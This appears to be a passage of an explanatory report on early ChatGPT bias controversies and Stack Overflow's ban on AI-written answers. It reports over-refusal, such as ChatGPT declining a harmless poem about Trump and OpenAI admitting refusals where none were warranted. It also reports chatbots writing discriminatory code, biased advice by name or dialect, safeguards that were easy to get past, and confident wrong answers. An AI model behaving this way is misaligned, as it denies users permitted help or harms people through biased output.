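Altman responded by suggesting that people give such answers a "thumbs down", the button for reporting a bad reply. This suggestion fitted OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, but Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that the company was leaving the problem to its users. He wanted "a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals". He told The Intercept that people choose how to train these models and on what data, so the outputs reflect the companies' choices.

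Piantadosi had the stronger argument in this exchange, because users can't report a bias they don't notice, just as they can't report a false statement they believe. If ChatGPT gives a woman slightly different career advice than it would give a man, she sees only her own answer.

OpenAI changed the reply. Within days, Alba reported, ChatGPT was answering the scientist prompt by saying that it was "not appropriate" to judge a scientist by race or gender. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* records that the 30 January 2023 version gave a similar answer and listed education, experience and hard work as more relevant.

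### The charge of censorship

Some people thought ChatGPT already had too many safeguards. On 3 December, the day before Piantadosi's thread, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted that AI regulation, AI ethics and AI safety all equalled "AI censorship". He added that AI is a tool for people to use, so "Censoring AI = censoring people."

Piantadosi answered, through The Intercept, that the term censorship does not apply to a computer program, and that nobody should want many harmful programs written, such as those that help commit fraud. His first point does not address Andreessen's, which was about the people using the program. His second point is stronger. A user whom ChatGPT refuses can still write the torture program by hand, so the refusal withholds help without silencing anyone. Refusals can still be unfair if ChatGPT helps only one side of an argument.

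Conservatives soon complained of bias. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023) describes a tweet, viewed 29 million times, which showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then writing one about Joe Biden. Critics accused OpenAI's staff of deliberately blocking certain topics, and also said that the answers ChatGPT did give leaned left. The commentator Alexander Zubatov thought some of the disclaimers looked "hard coded".

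People at OpenAI told Semafor that no rule or training was aimed at Trump, and that they could not explain the refusal. Semafor guessed that the model may have learned to avoid his name because trainers had marked down inflammatory replies and much of the writing about him online is inflammatory. If so, ChatGPT refused the harmless poem and wrote the harmful scientist program for related reasons, reacting in each case to superficial features of the request.

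OpenAI conceded both kinds of error in a blog post on 16 February 2023. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, quoted its promise to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases" and its admission that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and didn't refuse when it should. The company also planned to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour, even if OpenAI strongly disagreed with the results. It would keep some limits, because extreme customisation might produce chatbots that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

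### Measuring political bias

Evidence of left-leaning answers went beyond a few screenshots. *ChatGPT and Anti-White Bias* (Wroblewski, 2023) cites a study by David Rozado in which ChatGPT scored left of centre on 14 of 15 political orientation tests. However, such tests make the model pick from fixed answers, which is not how most people use it.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a later experiment that gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. All except Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the safeguards on the others were easy to get past.

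OpenAI published its own test for political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative. Another model graded the replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly charged liberal prompts led to the least neutral answers.

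The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political conversations must be higher.

### Jobs, names and dialects

Wang and Singh (2024), in *It Is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework*, tested career-related answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the free and paid versions of ChatGPT in March 2024. Both gave accurate and gender-neutral answers about salaries, duties and qualifications. The researchers then requested ten short stories, ten poems and ten limericks about each occupation with at least 500,000 American workers, and counted the pronouns. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

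| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Stories with female pronouns | Poems | Limericks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labourers | 4.9% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Drivers | 8.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Software developers | 21.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Cashiers | 71.8% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Registered nurses | 87.9% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Across all the occupations, the correlation between the share of women in the job and the share of texts with female pronouns was at least 0.97 for both models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wang and Singh counted this as a failure because they wanted an even split, though they acknowledged that other targets were possible. The result fits Ackerman's mirror analogy well. The scientist program of 2022 was worse than a mirror because it turned a common association into a rule that excluded everyone else.

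Wang and Singh also repeated a version of Piantadosi's experiment, asking for code to identify a good programmer from demographic data. GPT-4 objected every time. GPT-3.5 objected to any request that mentioned race and to those that mentioned only gender, but it wrote the code for age alone and for gender and age together. Its age-only code defined a good programmer as someone between 25 and 40, and its code for gender and age defined one as a man over 30 or a woman over 25. OpenAI's early correction had evidently not generalized to all such requests in the older model.

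By July 2025 the original prompt no longer worked on most chatbots. In *Coding, Data Science, A.I. catch-All*, forum user nycfan quoted an Atlantic article whose writer had tried almost the same words. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI refused, and only Grok 4 complied.

Few people ask ChatGPT to rate scientists by race. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested whether ordinary users get different answers because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers took the first message of a real conversation and generated replies to it under different names. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted cases where the difference ran against the stereotype.

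One example was a request for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers differed between a user called Ashley and one called Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

The study covered six models and millions of conversations. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from random English prompts, and the quality of the answers did not differ measurably between groups. The rate was highest in stories, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the low rates were due in large part to this training.

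OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that the judging model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the racial results are less certain. The study also did not cover judgments about third parties, which Piantadosi had asked ChatGPT to make. Advice may still vary in ways that the average hides. Bustos (2026), in *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos*, reports that the charity Plan International found that ChatGPT's job and pay advice differed by the asker's gender.

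In a Nature study, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models attached more negative traits to the writers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who spoke African American English, compared with 22.8% of those who spoke standard American English.

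When the same researchers asked the models openly about Black people, the answers were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved the models' answers about race without removing their prejudice about dialect. This seriously limits OpenAI's reassuring result, since Eloundou and colleagues changed the name but not the user's writing. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports new research in which language models again linked English dialects with stereotypes.

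### Bias in generated code in 2026

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) is relevant to the objection that Piantadosi's prompts invited bias. It compares programs that had to use every personal attribute on a list with programs for which the model could choose the attributes. Bias was common when the model had to use them all. When it could choose, bias by sex fell considerably, but some bias remained. The wording of the request therefore explains only part of the problem.

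Sun, Chen and colleagues used more realistic tasks in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026). Nine models wrote code to assess job applicants, college applicants and patients. The data included sensitive attributes such as race and gender, but also relevant ones such as skills, grades or the severity of an illness, and the models were given an example of a fair program. The models could have ignored race, which was hardly possible with Piantadosi's prompt.

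Sun and colleagues counted a program as biased if it gave different scores to different groups, for instance by adding points for men. On average, 64% of programs were biased when the models wrote code directly. When the models reasoned first, this fell to 40%, but the average quality score of the code also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. Under this strict definition, a program that gave extra points to applicants from poor families would also count as biased, though some colleges might want that.

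The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and none was a version of ChatGPT. The rates may well be lower for the leading models.

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether describing the programmer changes the code a model writes. They gave two models ordinary programming problems along with one of 18 descriptions, which varied in nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. With a description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct solutions was on average 1.54 percentage points lower than without one. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, rose with every one of the 18 descriptions, by 3.4% to 5.7%.

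Every description helped the second model, so much of the effect may come from adding any description at all rather than from prejudice against a particular group. However, up to 65% of responses contained some irrelevant trace of the programmer's described identity, such as a greeting from the person's culture.

Sun and colleagues also tried a program that looks for biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model produces any code. It reduced bias by about 84% on average and largely preserved the code's quality. It cannot catch all bias, because the models sometimes wrote biased code after unbiased reasoning.

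## Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers

Within five days of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow's moderators had banned users from posting its answers on the site. Most of ChatGPT's early errors misled only the person who had typed the question, but errors in answers posted on Stack Overflow could also mislead other readers who relied on them.

Anyone can ask or answer programming questions on Stack Overflow. The questions and answers stay public so that people with the same problem can find them years later. Readers vote answers up or down, which moves the better ones towards the top, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Writers earn reputation points when readers vote for their answers, and with enough points they can edit or close other people's posts. Elected volunteer moderators can also delete posts and suspend accounts. The company that owns the site also runs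 Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites, and leaves most of the quality control to users.

### The temporary ban

ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday, and by the weekend users were posting large numbers of its answers on Stack Overflow. The moderators on duty believed they had no right to impose a permanent rule on everybody, but had a duty to keep the site working while users and the company discussed one. After consulting the company, they posted a temporary ban on Monday 5 December 2022, as question 421831 on Meta Stack Overflow, where users discuss the site's rules. Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) covered only text from ChatGPT.

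The moderators' first reason was accuracy. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted their judgment that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". They did not give the rate, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), a copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, still contains no measured error rate. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as "Thousands of Incorrect ChatGPT-Produced Answers Posted on Stack Overflow", but the moderators had counted thousands of answers without saying how many were wrong.

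The moderators' main complaint was that ChatGPT's answers looked good even when they were wrong, as OpenAI had warned, and took almost no effort to produce. Inaccuracy alone would hardly justify a ban, since people post wrong answers too, but many users were posting ChatGPT's answers without the expertise or willingness to check them. Finding the mistakes often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject well, and there were far too many answers for the volunteers to read that carefully.

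### Writing time and checking time

Checking can quickly fall behind when people paste in answers from ChatGPT. Suppose, hypothetically, that a programmer needs 30 minutes to write an answer and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check it. One reviewer can then keep up with two writers. But if copying a question into ChatGPT and pasting back the reply takes one minute, one person can post 60 answers an hour, and checking them as fast as they arrive takes 15 reviewers.

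Votes could not easily make up for the lack of reviewers, because a wrong answer that is clear and confidently worded may well collect a few upvotes before an expert sees it.

Stack Overflow's moderators wrote that they would deal with "users, rather than individual posts", and would impose sanctions even if the posts were otherwise acceptable. This was the harshest part of the rule, and the same arithmetic explains it. In the invented example, a reviewer who checks two of the 60 answers and then suspends the account spends half an hour and saves 14.5 hours. An exception for good answers would have removed this saving, because somebody would have had to read every answer to identify the good ones.

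The ban also restricted careful users. An expert who tested and corrected a ChatGPT draft before posting it broke the rule just as much as someone who pasted 60 answers unread.

### How often the answers were wrong

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) later provided the best test of the accuracy claim, putting 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The sample had similar numbers of popular, average and little-read questions, about half of them from after ChatGPT's release, and was balanced between conceptual questions, how-to questions and requests for help with faulty code. The researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation and checked the replies sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources.

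Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's replies, and 77% were wordier than they needed to be. Errors appeared in 58% of replies to new questions, compared with 47% for older ones, and in 58% of replies to the least-read questions, compared with 45% for the most popular. The researchers attributed both differences to how much the training text contained on a subject. The questions most in need of an answer on Stack Overflow are new and often obscure, the kinds on which ChatGPT did worse.

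The 52% includes every reply with at least one false statement, even if the code in it worked, so some of those replies may still have been useful. The researchers did not check the human answers in the same way, so we can't say how much worse ChatGPT was than the people it was replacing.

The types of error support the moderators' claim that mistakes were hard to spot. ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of the faulty replies, and 28% contained faulty code. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports as soon as someone tries to run the program. Wrong logic, which may give wrong results even though the program runs, accounted for 48% of the code errors, and misused or invented functions accounted for 39%.

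Labelling the replies took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes each. That includes developing the categories and judging style, so a moderator looking only for errors would probably be faster. Still, the 15 minutes in the invented example does not seem exaggerated.

Kabir and colleagues also watched 12 programmers, all but one of them students, compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The participants could search the web and run the code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred its answers 35% of the time, citing their thoroughness and polished language, though the group was too small for these percentages to be precise. On average they judged about five pairs in 20 minutes, or two minutes per answer, which is probably longer than most people spend before voting.

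Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, also tested ChatGPT and Meta's language model LLaMA on Stack Overflow questions. Both models rivalled human experts but did not outperform them in some domains. These studies vindicate the moderators' judgment of early ChatGPT, but they are not evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at programming.

### The 2023 strike

Stack Overflow's ban punished users for posting answers written with ChatGPT, whatever their quality, so moderators had to determine how an answer had been written. In May 2023 the company decided that they couldn't do this reliably.

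On 29 May the moderators received a private policy, which Stack Exchange (2023) published two months later. The company had run detectors, programs meant to recognise AI text, on posts written before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly attributed 32% of these posts to AI. Counting a post as AI-written if either of two detectors flagged it raised the error rate to about 50%. Requiring both to flag it lowered the rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

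The company worried more about unfairness. It cited research in which detectors misclassified 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. It then compared each country's share of suspensions for AI use with its share of activity on the site. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many.

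The company therefore told moderators to stop suspending people for using AI unless they freely admitted it. It counted some accidents as admissions, such as pasting in ChatGPT's statement of its knowledge cutoff date. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers, but only based on the quality of the answers. This meant checking every answer again, which the moderators had introduced the ban to avoid.

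On 5 June many moderators and other volunteers went on strike. According to DevClass, a news site for programmers, the moderators mainly complained that they could no longer do their job of checking quality and that the company had imposed the policy without properly consulting them.

Stack Overflow's moderators also disputed the evidence. They said they had not used detectors as a primary reason for action, and that most of them may not have used detectors at all. They looked at other signs, such as a sudden change in a user's writing style. If so, the 32% figure described a tool and was little evidence of how moderators made their decisions.

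Even when a moderator used a detector, the share of accusations that were false could differ from the 32% of human posts it wrongly flagged, because that share also depended on how many of the suspected posts ChatGPT had written. Suppose a moderator suspects 100 posts and ChatGPT wrote 90 of them. A detector that catches all 90 and wrongly flags three of the other ten produces 93 accusations, about 3% of them false. If ChatGPT wrote only ten of the 100, the same detector would flag those ten and about 29 human posts, so most of the accusations would be false. The company confused these two quantities when it discussed the 50% figure.

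The differences between countries also have more than one possible explanation. Several users replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. In the site's 2023 survey, respondents from India were the most likely to use AI tools or plan to, at 83.6%. One of the moderators' negotiators agreed that real bias would be serious, and pointed out that only the company had the location data needed to investigate it.

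In June the company's head of community management, Philippe, also defended the policy publicly in *GPT on the platform*. He presented data on the detectors' errors and suggested that false accusations might partly explain why fewer people were answering questions. That is plausible, because people suspended for work they wrote themselves have little reason to come back. Users asked what share of those suspended had never used ChatGPT, which could have settled the argument, but they did not get the figure.

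The company was right that detectors were a poor basis for punishing anyone but, as the moderators said, it had made the ban almost impossible to enforce. The settlement of 2 August reflected both points. Moderators could again remove posts as AI-written if they found one strong sign or several weak ones. The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, so that people could not learn to avoid them. Stack Exchange withdrew the May policy, called it "obviously flawed in a number of ways", and apologised to moderators who felt that it had accused them of racism. The company also agreed to warn users about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box, because many of the people moderators had caught did not know about it.

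### A standing ban alongside the company's own AI

The temporary rule became a standing one after users voted overwhelmingly for it. The company let each site in its network choose its own policy. On Stack Overflow, the ban now covers all generative AI, meaning any program that writes text or code as ChatGPT does, and it was still in force in July 2026. It applies to everything except the description on a user's own profile. It even forbids using AI to reword an answer that a person wrote unaided, which must be hardest on people less comfortable in English. According to Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will usually delete such posts, and their writers lose any reputation earned from them. Repeat offenders may be suspended.

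The rule still gives a low rate of correct answers as its main reason. That rate needs to be measured again, because the claim began as a judgment about a model from 2022. Better models also make errors slower to find. If each check takes 15 minutes and half of the answers are wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 30 minutes on average. If only 2% are wrong, finding one takes 12.5 hours. The errors do less harm in total, but hardly anybody would look for them.

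DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* lists several further reasons from the site's help pages that depend less on accuracy. Users expect a human to have written the answers, and AI cannot reliably cite its sources, a fault that also put invented references into papers and court filings. Anyone who wanted an AI answer could also easily get one elsewhere. This last reason is the most durable because it would hold even if the AI's answer were perfect.

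Meanwhile, the company was building its own AI products. The first, OverflowAI, dates to 2023, the year of the strike (Stack Overflow, 2025). The company later added AI Assist, a chatbot that draws on the site's old questions and answers. DevClass also reported on an experiment with AI-written answers elsewhere in the network.

Some users called this a contradiction, and in part it is. If readers come to the site for answers by people, its chatbot does not provide those either. But an AI tool that the company labels and runs itself does not earn anyone reputation or fill the moderators' queue, so the workload argument does not apply to it.

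### What the ban changed

The ban's effects are difficult to measure because it began five days after ChatGPT's release. Any change on Stack Overflow in December 2022 could be due to the ban or the release.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in Information Systems Research, compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. People on both sites could use ChatGPT, so a change that appears only on Stack Overflow is more likely to come from the ban. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more linguistically complex and more positive in tone than those on Reddit. They also received more upvotes, which suggests that readers thought they were better. The questions did not change noticeably.

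The study also found that people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow after the ban, and that there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors. These declines are harder to attribute to the ban, because ChatGPT may have been a better substitute for Stack Overflow's narrow technical questions than for Reddit's looser conversations. If so, Stack Overflow would have lost more people than Reddit even without a ban. The researchers checked their results against Italy's temporary national ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which gives some independent support.

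A working paper from July 2026 suggests that the effect of a ban depends on the community. It found that bans make answering less efficient where language models can give reliable answers and people interact little, but that after a ban people put more information into their questions and answers and engaged more with each other. If this is right, the case for Stack Overflow's ban has weakened as models have improved, at least for routine questions.

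### The fall in questions

Stack Overflow has lost nearly all of its new questions since ChatGPT appeared. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
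| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. Counts for recent months can also change. The July 2026 figure was first reported as 1,442 but had dropped to 1,175 by late October.

The decline began long before ChatGPT. From the peak to November 2022, the monthly number fell by 47%, or about 7% a year. Over the next three years and ten months it fell by 99%, or about 71% a year. Whatever caused the earlier decline may therefore not explain the much faster one that followed.

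Many users blame the decline in earlier years on the site's culture, in which regulars quickly closed questions as duplicates and were often rude to beginners. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that programmers had turned to videos and, from around 2020, to groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. In the newsletter's view, Stack Overflow had stopped innovating and did not respond to either.

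The obvious explanation for the collapse is that people now ask an AI assistant, which replies in seconds and never closes a question. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) supports this. It compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT handled less well at the time. By June 2023, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen significantly relative to these sites.

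None of this shows that the ban caused the collapse. The ban stopped people from posting AI answers, but anyone could still ask a question. It may have driven away some contributors, especially any that moderators wrongly accused, and slower answers could then have discouraged people from asking. These effects probably mattered much less than the convenience of asking the AI directly.

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to predictions of its demise. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who argued that people now reach the site's knowledge in other ways, and that neither the knowledge nor the company is disappearing. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. The company said developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. It added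 that the public site is only part of its business, that it also sells knowledge tools to companies, and that its content helps train AI models. It had also launched a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share solutions and check each other's.

The reply is a fair defence of the company, which can survive without many new questions, but a weaker defence of the public site. If developers were asking many more advanced questions there, the monthly total would not be below 1,000. The old answers also become less useful as programming languages and tools change. Cornelißen points out that a solution from an AI assistant usually stays in one person's chat history, where neither other programmers nor future models can learn from it. Cornelißen regards it as an open question whether models can learn enough about new tools from documentation and code.
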